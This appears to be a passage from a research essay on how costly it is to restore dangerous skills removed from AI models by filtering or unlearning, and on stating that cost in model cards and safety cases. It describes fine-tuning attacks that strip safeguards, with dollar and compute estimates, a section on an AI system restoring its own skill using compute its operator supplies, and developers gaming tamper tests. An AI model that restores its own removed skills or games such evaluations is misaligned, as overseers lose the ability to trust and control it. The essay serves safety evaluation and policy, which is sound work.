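The gain on professional-level hacking challenges was within the margin of error, and no model completed any of five simulated network attacks unaided. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would need 367 tries at each professional challenge to solve 75% of them. They note that that many tries might be feasible for a well-resourced actor searching open-source code in private, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system. Two actors with the same money can therefore get different results from the same model.

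OpenAI had also filtered hazardous biology out of gpt-oss's pretraining text and cut several other biology datasets by about half. To look for an effect of the cut, Wallace and colleagues compared gpt-oss with o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose biology data OpenAI had not cut in this way. After both models were trained in the same way not to refuse requests, they did about equally well in biology. The researchers suggest that an adversary might therefore gain little, at least quickly, from further pretraining on biology text.

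This is weak evidence about filtering. The two models probably differ in other ways, and halving the text still leaves a model plenty to learn from. The strict filter in *Deep Ignorance* removed almost everything on the subject. Wallace and colleagues also acknowledge that further pretraining on the removed documents might have raised the scores more than reinforcement learning did. Their adversary could easily have afforded the compute. Training gpt-oss-120b on 300 million tokens, as in the longest *Deep Ignorance* attack, would cost less than $150 even at a tenth of the chip speed assumed earlier.

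### METR's questions about other actors

METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, reviewed OpenAI's method under a nondisclosure agreement. It made 17 recommendations, six of which it marked as urgent. In one of those six, METR asked OpenAI to clarify its assumptions about low-resource actors' compute, machine-learning expertise and access to data.

METR counts this recommendation as implemented and refers readers to the paper's threat model, but that passage describes the expert with the seven-figure budget. OpenAI says it clarified the assumptions about low-resource actors and left cost estimates for later. The paper comes closest to describing a weaker actor in a footnote, where it says that assembling some of the training data probably took more expertise than a novice has.

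The omission mattered little here, because if a strong adversary can't reach the threshold by any method, a weaker one with fewer methods can't either. If the strong adversary had succeeded, however, OpenAI would have needed to know how few resources would have been enough. Wallace and colleagues expect that even small open models may reach High if progress continues, and a developer will then need the figures for low-resource actors.

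METR also objected that OpenAI had not published clear criteria for rating a model High. OpenAI replied that it had set internal thresholds in advance for biology and chemistry, but did not share them. Outsiders therefore know roughly what the adversary could spend but not what score would have counted as success.

The review did not cover actors with more resources than the adversary OpenAI assumed, whether they increased the model's dangerous abilities on purpose or by accident. METR's example is a biology start-up that extensively retrains the model and then releases the weights for others to build on.

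### Restoring a skill by accident

A start-up like this wants a better research tool and has no interest in weapons. Hossain and colleagues call such cases accidental tampering, in which a developer adapts a model for a harmless purpose and unintentionally weakens its safeguards. Similarly, Wallace and colleagues say that fine-tuning a model for general science could improve its dangerous abilities as a by-product.

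A high recovery cost may deter a misuser, who would be paying for the dangerous skill alone, but not the start-up, which would spend the money anyway. For this class, it makes more sense to base the budget on the kind and amount of training that legitimate firms do. A developer could fine-tune the model on a typical commercial collection of biology text and then run the proxy test.

Very little harmless training may restore the skill if the developer only suppressed it, as happened with the circuit-broken model in *Deep Ignorance* and with RepNoise. Data filtering should hold up better against firms in unrelated fields. The dollar figures may overstate its protection against a biology firm, because the firm already owns the kind of text that other actors would have to collect.

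### An AI system that restores its own skill

The actor could also be the AI system itself. Clymer and colleagues' inability argument accounts for this possibility by requiring that the system keep failing the proxy tasks even as it learns. The system doesn't need its own money, because it can use whatever computing power, internet access and time its operator gives it.

That could be enough for a substantial attempt. Rank and colleagues gave agents ten hours on one H100 chip to fine-tune another model, and the longest attack in *Deep Ignorance* would take about six hours at full efficiency. An agent working on a small model might therefore get enough chip time from an operator who only wanted it to run routine training jobs overnight. This calculation covers only resources, and those agents were following instructions to train other models, so neither shows whether a system would try to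 restore its own skill.

A system's ability to change its own weights is probably the easiest route to block. An agent built on a closed model normally reaches the model through the developer's interface, while an open model's weights may be on the same machine as the agent. But the system might recover the skill without changing its weights, by looking up the missing material, which helped the filtered models in *Deep Ignorance*, or by downloading a second model that has the skill. The budget therefore has to cover everything the system can reach. The operator can limit this budget directly by restricting what the system may use.

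### Dollars or a share of the training cost

In an online exchange in 2024, a commenter asked researchers working on defences against harmful fine-tuning what attack budget they had in mind. One of their tests had used a single pass through 10,000 examples, which the commenter considered tiny. The commenter suggested a budget of at least $1 million, and perhaps much more, if the concern was open-source developers removing a model's safety training, and 1% to 10% of the cost of training a model from scratch if it was China or a large terrorist group. One of the researchers agreed that the attacks in their paper had been very small.

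Under these suggestions, the state would have less money than the hobbyists if the model was cheap to train. Training gpt-oss-120b cost about $6.3 million in compute, so the state would have between $63,000 and $630,000. For the state's budget to exceed $1 million, the model must have cost more than $10 million to train if the state gets 10% of that cost, or more than $100 million if it gets 1%. A model trained with 10²⁶ FLOP would cost about $150 million at the chip speed and price used earlier, so the state would have $1.5 million to $15 million.

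A percentage of the model's training cost shows how close an attack comes to the point where the attacker might as well train a new model. It is a poor guide to what a state can afford, because a state's resources don't depend on how much the model cost to train. A better budget is the amount the actor can spend, up to the cost of training an equivalent model.

A $1 million budget is reasonable for hobbyists because there are many of them and they share their results. RAND similarly notes that its estimates give the chance that a single operation succeeds, and that the chance of a success would be higher if many groups tried. Suppose 1,000 people each spend $1,000 and each has a 0.5% chance of restoring a skill. If their attempts are independent, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰⁰ ≈ 99%. A test that assumes one amateur with $1,000 would have only a 0.5% chance of restoring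 the skill, so it would almost always miss this risk.

The commenter saw no promising way to stop the best-funded attackers from fine-tuning a model. The researcher conceded that defences against fine-tuning would do nothing against groups that could train their own models, but thought they could still be valuable if training eventually cost billions of dollars and governments could trace large training runs. An attacker would then have more reason to modify an existing model, since training a new one would be hard to hide.

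### Attack potential in computer security

Evaluators of ordinary computer products have a more detailed way to describe attackers. Under Common Criteria (2022), an international method for evaluating the security of IT products, they calculate the "attack potential" that an attack requires. They score five factors, most of which have a counterpart for AI models:

| Factor | What evaluators score | Counterpart in restoring a skill |
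|---|---|---|
| Elapsed time | From less than a day to more than six months | The same |
| Expertise | Layman, proficient, expert or several kinds of expert | Separate ratings for machine learning and the dangerous subject |
| Knowledge of the product | What the attacker must know about its design | Largely public for open weights, though details of the filtering may be secret |
| Window of opportunity | How much access to the product the attack needs | Unlimited for open weights, limited by monitoring for closed ones |
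| Equipment | Hardware, software and other tools | Mostly rented compute |

Each factor earns points, and the total corresponds to a grade of attacker: Basic, Enhanced-Basic, Moderate, High or beyond High. As an invented example, suppose expert skill is worth 5 points and each month of work is worth 3. An attack that takes an expert one month scores 8, and one that takes a layman three months scores 9, so the two are about equally demanding. Common Criteria explicitly allows for such trade-offs, since expertise or equipment can replace time, and tells evaluators to use the combination with the lower score.

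Under Common Criteria, a product can pass at one grade even if a stronger attacker could break it. Evaluators report the remaining weakness as a "residual vulnerability". The same approach would work for AI models. A developer could report that a model counts as lacking a capability if the attacker is a skilled individual, but that a funded group restored it. For products that combine several components, Common Criteria also has evaluators re-examine old weaknesses if new technology has made them much easier to exploit. A similar review would suit AI models because the cost of recovering a capability falls over time.

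The point values would not carry over. Common Criteria warns that they are "not mathematically proven" and may need adjusting for different technologies. Researchers can't yet set new values with much confidence because they have made too few serious attempts to restore filtered skills. Adding up the points would also be misleading, because it lets a large amount of one resource make up for a lack of any other, and extra compute, for example, can't fully replace missing text on a specialist subject.

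The table has no separate entry for data, although data may be the largest expense in restoring a filtered skill. Adding one would be easy, since evaluators already adapt the factors to different products. For example, guidance from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, adds a factor for "open samples", copies of a product whose secrets the attacker knows. A harder problem is that a model can be copied. Someone who breaks into one device usually has to repeat the attack on the next, while someone who restores a skill can give the finished model to everybody.

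### Worst-case and most likely actors

Researchers disagree about which actor to assume. Hossain and colleagues assume the worst case for open weights. They give the attacker complete access and report the damage from the most harmful of many attacks. *Risk Under Pressure* argues for realistic budgets. Real attackers have limited compute and want a good return on it, so a defender should try to make attacks require enough compute to deter them.

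In practice, nobody tests the true worst case. Casper and colleagues say that trying every kind of tampering would take too much compute, and that researchers still don't know which kinds to use for a worst-case estimate.

If the assumed actor is too strong, a developer may withhold a useful model or give up on safeguards that would have stopped most people. A very large budget also hides differences between safeguards. Both the unlearned and the token-filtered models of Rathi and Radford would fail a test that allowed $1 million, so a developer would have little reason to choose the stronger safeguard.

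If the assumed actor is too weak, a developer may release a model whose dangerous skill a better-equipped group can restore, and the release of an open model cannot be undone.

The person who restores a skill may also be different from the person who misuses it. OpenAI's High threshold is about help to novices, but OpenAI's test assumed an expert would do the training. This makes sense for open weights, since a novice can download what an expert has published. The budget should therefore match the resources of the strongest actor likely to share the result, even if the most likely misuser is a novice.

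By that standard, a seven-figure budget was reasonable for gpt-oss. The more serious omission was the biology start-up, which might have better data than OpenAI collected and would have a commercial reason to publish its model. A secret state programme is dangerous in its own right but less likely to share what it makes.

For a closed model, it is more sensible to start with the resources of the strongest likely user of the developer's interface, and to make a separate estimate for an actor who could steal the weights. If experts can also open accounts, assuming a novice would be too generous to the developer. A budget based on a state with full access to the weights would show what could happen after a theft, but it would greatly overstate what ordinary customers can do.

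## What evaluations, safety arguments and model cards would have to state

The European Union's rules and the American guidelines on testing AI models do not call for developers to state what it would cost to restore a missing skill, but both call for much of the information needed to estimate that cost, including who might attack the model and how hard the testers tried.

### What regulators ask for

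The EU's Code of Practice is a voluntary way for developers to meet their obligations under the AI Act. Its rules on dangerous capabilities are in the European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* and cover only the most advanced models. The Act presumes that a model belongs to this group if its training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP.

Under Appendix 3.2 of the chapter, developers who sign the Code agree to bring out a model's abilities at least as well as the relevant misusers could. The listed methods include fine-tuning. Developers also agree to test their safeguards against fine-tuning attacks and to consider how likely the safeguards are to weaken later. Testers should have enough compute and time, and the suggested minimum for most risks is 20 business days.

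Each developer then sends the EU's AI Office a report on the model. It covers how the testers elicited the model's abilities, what access and resources they had, and what would make the developer's case for safety fail. The developer doesn't have to include the cheapest successful attack or the budget up to which it thinks the model lacks a skill, and it doesn't have to publish the full report.

Developers must update the report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless the model's capabilities haven't changed. That exception works poorly for open weights, because the cost of restoring a skill falls while the released file stays the same. A developer that learns its assessment was materially inaccurate must still update the report. A new attack at a tenth of the old cost should trigger an update, but a gradual fall in prices might not.

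The second draft of the U.S. AI Safety Institute's voluntary guidelines, *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (NIST AI 800-1, 2025), recommends that evaluators account for any gap between their own resources and an attacker's. If the red team is weaker than the attacker, the developer can give it more access or an easier task. The developer should also find the lowest level of access at which the red team succeeds, and record the team's expertise, resources and time. These records would contain most of the information needed to state a recovery cost.

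The draft's definition covers models that "could be easily modified to exhibit" dangerous abilities. It therefore already depends on recovery cost, but it gives no figure for "easily".

The draft seems to have stalled. NIST closed its consultation on 15 March 2025, and Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* lists no later step. Newer work on standards deals mostly with how to run and score tests. NIST asked for comments on one such draft, *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations*, by 31 March 2026. In July, NAAIMES (2026), a network of government AI institutes, published a best-practice document that excludes both red-team testing of safeguards and the interpretation of results. Official guidance is therefore advancing faster on how to obtain a low score than on what the score shows about an attacker.

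### What developers' frameworks ask for

Anthropic's Risk Reports would be a good place to state a recovery cost, which needs a date and an independent check. The company's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which took effect on 8 July, provides for these reports to be published regularly. According to AI News' *Anthropic revises AI safety policy*, they come out every three to six months and cover the models' capabilities, threat scenarios and safeguards. In April, Anthropic authorised its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, to request outside review of the reports.

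Constantin (2026) reported in August, in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, that OpenAI has been rewriting its Preparedness Framework, which sets its capability thresholds. In September, OpenAI announced in *Path to Astra* that its Astra model had reached the Critical threshold for hacking, explaining that Astra could find and exploit unknown flaws in well-protected systems "with the right tools and access". OpenAI stated the conditions under which the skill was present. A claim that a skill is absent should state similar conditions and preferably quantify them.

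Later that month, OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* described full safety cases as an aspiration. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* set out separate protections for three stages: sandboxes during research, alignment tests and close monitoring while staff use a model, and defences against misuse and misalignment after release. The recovery budget could differ at each stage, because the main actor during research is the AI system itself, while staff use adds insiders and release adds the public.

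### What model cards disclose

In November 2025, the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from AI, compared eight developers' disclosures with the Code's rule on elicitation. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had disclosed some of their methods. The institute entered "Not Mentioned" for the other five developers' models, Llama 4, Grok-4, DeepSeek R1, GLM-4.6 and Qwen3-Max. Llama 4, R1 and GLM-4.6 have open weights, so their developers can't withdraw them if the tests missed something.

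Readers couldn't work out a cost from what the three companies disclosed. Anthropic allowed five attempts on a virology test, OpenAI allowed 12 on hacking challenges, and Google DeepMind allowed between 10 and 50. Google DeepMind also gave run times for its tests of machine-learning research, either 43 runs of 45 minutes or 16 runs of two hours, about 32 hours in both cases. OpenAI mentioned special training and prompting in its system card but didn't link them to particular tests.

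Results from fine-tuning attacks are rarer still. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight model, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported running such attacks before its release, and they kept that statement in the version of their paper published in March 2026.

NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) compares how well Kimi K3, a Chinese model, and other models turn a known software flaw into a working attack. Its 95% confidence intervals are useful for comparing scores but don't show how much a week of fine-tuning would raise a score.

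### A standard statement

A developer could give the necessary information in a short standard form. No regulator or developer uses the form proposed below. Existing rules and research support the individual fields, as the last column shows, but nobody has tested them together.

| Field | What the developer would write | Support for the field |
|---|---|---|
| Skill and proxy test | The dangerous skill, the test that stands in for it, and why failing the test implies lacking the skill | Goemans and colleagues; U.S. AI Safety Institute |
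| Recovery threshold | The score that counts as recovery, and the required probability of reaching it | *Immunization against harmful fine-tuning attacks*; *Risk Under Pressure* |
| Access | Prompts only, fine-tuning through the developer, or the weights | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Actor class | The money, skill, time and access of the strongest actor covered | European Commission; Zhang; Common Criteria |
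| Data | The kind and amount of text, and the cost of collecting it | O'Brien and colleagues |
| Compute | FLOP or chip-hours, including failed runs | Henderson and colleagues |
| Expertise | The testers' experience in machine learning and in the dangerous subject | U.S. AI Safety Institute; European Commission |
| Person-hours | Working time, including time spent writing code | U.S. AI Safety Institute |
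| Methods tried | Every kind of attack, with the cheapest success and the largest failure | European Commission; Qi and colleagues |
| Recovery curve | The best score so far at several levels of spending | Dahlgren and Muhamed |
| Baselines | Results for the untreated model, for a network trained from scratch, and for other available models | Henderson and colleagues; U.S. AI Safety Institute |
| Uncertainty | The spread between repeated runs, and a judgement about untried methods | Qi and colleagues; NIST |
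| Date and expiry | When the testing ended, when the claim lapses, and what would end it sooner | European Commission; *tamper resistance is a moving target we might not hit* |

Each set of figures for data, compute, expertise and person-hours should come from a single attack. Suppose one attack took 40 expert hours and $50 of compute, and another took 2 hours and $5,000. A card that gave the lower figure for each resource would describe an attack that took 2 hours and $50, which nobody has carried out.

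The form asks for both the cheapest success and the largest failure because only a success puts a firm limit on the recovery cost.

### The statement for *Deep Ignorance*

*Deep Ignorance* publishes enough figures for its strictly filtered model to fill in about half of the form. The FLOP and dollar figures are estimates calculated earlier from the paper's numbers.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Skill and proxy test | Knowledge relevant to biological weapons, tested with WMDP-Bio |
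| Recovery threshold | Blank |
| Access | The weights |
| Actor class | Blank |
| Data | About 24,000 specialist papers, used twice, or about 300 million tokens. O'Brien and colleagues guess that a suitable collection could cost tens of thousands of dollars |
| Compute | About 1.2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP for the longest run, or $19 to $26 at full efficiency. The cost of the whole search is blank |
| Expertise | Blank |
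| Person-hours | Blank |
| Methods tried | Fine-tuning of all weights or of add-on modules, worked examples in the prompt, manipulation of internal activity, and passages containing the answer. The passages worked |
| Recovery curve | For fine-tuning only, up to 10,000 steps |
| Baselines | Filtered model 35% with the options together and 24% with them separate, untreated model 43% and 36%, guessing about 25%. Pretraining from scratch cost about $45,000 |
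| Uncertainty | No probability of success. Rosati and colleagues' retest disputes the resistance |
| Date and expiry | First published in 2025, with no expiry date |

The researchers wanted to compare methods, so they did not need to specify an actor class or an expiry date, but a developer with the same results would need to specify both before claiming that the model lacks the skill.

If recovery means regaining 90% of the lost performance, the missing threshold is about 42% when the options are presented together and 35% when they are presented separately. The untreated model scored only slightly higher, so even a model that fully recovered on this test would still be weak at biology. A developer of a stronger model would need a harder test.

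The actor class is a bigger obstacle. The longest run would have cost only 2% to 3% of the $1,000 available to RAND's amateur, so the results can't show that the model lacks the skill at that budget. An amateur might still fail because they lack suitable text, but nobody has measured how much difference that would make.

Among the methods tried, the only success was answering questions from a supplied passage, which falls far short of carrying out a project with a search tool. Casper and colleagues point out that human experts are better than novices at searching the web for answers in their field, and that the same may be true of models. They knew of no direct test of this in large models, so the cost of this route must also be left blank.

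A fair summary for a model card might read: "Fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of specialist papers did not restore this model's knowledge in our tests, but the model can use such papers if someone supplies them. We have not tested larger budgets." This is less reassuring than "the model lacks dangerous biological knowledge", but more useful to someone deciding whether to release the model.

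### Using the statement in an inability argument

The usual inability argument has a premise that the system still fails its proxy tasks after fine-tuning. With a completed statement, the developer can say how much fine-tuning, and by whom. Let B be the recovery budget and D the expiry date:

1. Until D, nobody likely to restore the skill and misuse or share it has more resources than B.
2. Testers with at least those resources failed to bring the model to the recovery threshold.
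3. No method that the testers left out would reach the threshold within B before D.
4. A model below the threshold can't give anyone enough help to cause the harm.

Therefore, the model will not enable the harm before D.

Premises 2 and 3 together support the claim that the model lacks the skill at budget B. An outside reviewer can check premise 2 against the testers' logs. Premise 3 is a judgement about untried methods, and most of the risk of error comes from it. If the four premises are independent and a reviewer is 95% sure of each, the reviewer can be only about 81% sure of the conclusion.

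Goemans and colleagues recommend listing a safety case's defeaters, meaning specific reasons why its evidence might not support its claims. Premise 3 of this argument would fail if anyone restored the skill for less than B, which a cheaper AI agent for the engineering could make possible without any new method. Premise 1 would fail if a well-funded company published a restored copy, because everyone else could then download it. Premise 4 would fail if a study found that novices did much better with the model despite its low score.

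The release of another open model with the skill would leave all four premises standing, though the conclusion would matter less.

Developers who sign the Code also agree to include a safety margin that allows for under-elicitation and later changes. The margin could be the amount the testers spent without success divided by the amount the actor could spend. It would also help set the date when the safety claim expires. If the testers spent $100,000 and the actor has $10,000, the margin is tenfold. At the faster rate in the essay on tamper resistance, that margin lasts about 19 months, so a claim based on tests that ended in January 2027 should lapse by August 2028. At the slower rate, it would last almost seven years. Because the range is so wide, a developer of open weights should use the faster rate unless it has good evidence against it.

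### What changes with open weights

Goemans and colleagues' template includes a revision protocol, a procedure for updating the safety case when circumstances change. If someone finds a cheap way to restore a skill in a closed model through the developer's fine-tuning service, the developer can restrict the service, block accounts or withdraw the model. A short expiry date is therefore acceptable, because the developer can repeat the tests and still act on the results.

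After a developer releases a model's weights, it can still revise the document but can't change the release. Casper and colleagues give the example of gpt-oss-120b, which has more than 3 million downloads a month from one website. Goemans and colleagues say that a safety case for an open-weight system may need more foresight about how people could misuse it. Before release, the developer's statement would need to cover a larger budget, a longer period and a wider search.

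A developer could get some evidence from outside its own team by staging the release, first letting customers fine-tune the model through its interface and publishing the weights later. Casper and colleagues note that a developer running such a trial typically wouldn't want to restrict the training data, since the aim is to see realistic misuse. The developer could then compare customers' results with its own recovery curve. But people with secret methods would probably wait for the weights, so a trial in which no customer restored the skill wouldn't show that it was hard to restore.

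### A precedent in drug labelling

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) has dealt with a similar labelling problem for opioid painkillers that are made harder to crush or dissolve, so that people can't easily snort or inject them. People can still abuse all of these products. In its 2015 guidance on evaluating and labelling abuse-deterrent opioids, the FDA asked manufacturers to study how much effort it takes to defeat the protection, how the altered drug behaves in the body, and how much experienced drug users like it. Further studies, done after the product goes on sale, measure whether abuse has actually fallen.

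The label then describes the protection against each route of abuse. The OxyContin label, for example, stated that the tablet's properties should make injection difficult and reduce snorting, but that abuse by injection, snorting and swallowing was still possible. A model card could similarly report that a model resisted recovery of the missing capability through fine-tuning, but not through a prompt containing the missing material.

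The FDA also reserved the right to revise a label if abuse moved to a more dangerous route. Abuse did shift this way with Opana ER, another reformulated opioid. The FDA refused its maker an abuse-deterrent label in 2013, and in 2017 it asked the company to withdraw the drug because users had moved from snorting it to injecting it.

The precedent is good support for naming a route and admitting that the protection against it can be defeated. It is weaker support for publishing a dollar figure, because the labels describe difficulty in words. The FDA can also refuse a manufacturer's wording and study a product after it goes on sale, whereas many developers write their model cards without outside approval. Unlike a tablet, a restored model can be copied.

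### Costs of publishing the figure

Testing at this level would be expensive for small developers. Four people working for the Code's 20 business days would spend 640 hours, which costs $64,000 at $100 an hour. That is more than the $45,000 it cost to pretrain a *Deep Ignorance* model. But it is 0.4% of the roughly $15 million it would cost, at the same chip speed and price, to train a model at the Code's threshold of 10²⁵ FLOP. It is therefore reasonable to demand a full statement for the largest models. Small developers who use the same filter on similar models could share one set of tests if each checks a few results on its own model.

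Attackers could also use the information. Someone who reads that testers restored a skill for $200 learns that the attempt is worth making, and a description of the method would save them much of the work. The American draft guidelines recommend publishing as much detail as possible without endangering the public or making the safeguards ineffective. So the public card could give the test, actor class, cost range and dates, while regulators and outside reviewers receive the training text, settings and code. A developer considering open weights also has the figure before it releases them, which it can't undo. If $200 restores a dangerous skill, it is better to keep the weights closed, and attackers then can't use the method unless the weights leak.

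Secrecy makes the figure harder to check. Under the Code, developers normally can't delay publication by independent evaluators for more than 30 business days. That may be long enough for the developer of a closed model to block the attack, but the developer of an open model can't block it however long the delay.

Testers don't know enough to justify an exact dollar figure. Goemans and colleagues likewise avoided a numerical risk threshold in their template because nobody can yet evaluate one reliably. A recovery cost is easier to measure than the probability of a catastrophe, but estimates of it still vary widely. TAR was claimed to resist thousands of training steps, but independent testing found that it resisted only hundreds. NIST has analysed 22 models on three benchmarks to separate the sources of variation in their scores. This kind of analysis helps fill in the uncertainty field,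 but no statistical method can account for an attack that nobody has tried.

It would be more honest to report the recovery cost in wide bands. The budgets in RAND's five categories rise by factors of 10 or 100, which is about as much precision as the evidence allows. A developer could report that testers with the second category's resources failed to restore the capability and that nobody had tried with the third category's.

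Finally, developers could tune their models to resist the attacks listed in a standard test. Casper and colleagues warn that developers may game evaluations with superficial safeguards if there are no common tampering tests, but a fixed test could have the same effect. Rosati and colleagues have already shown that a change that takes little compute can slow a model's learning without altering any of its answers.

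Keeping test questions secret is a partial remedy. PYMNTS's *NIST Launches AI Model Evaluation Program* describes a government programme that tests models on data they haven't seen. In FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership*, Max Fenkell of Scale AI argues for such tests because models learn widely circulated ones, although his company has an interest in building them. But even if the questions are secret, a developer can prepare for a known attack, so outside testers would also have to choose some of the attacks after the developer has finished changing the weights.
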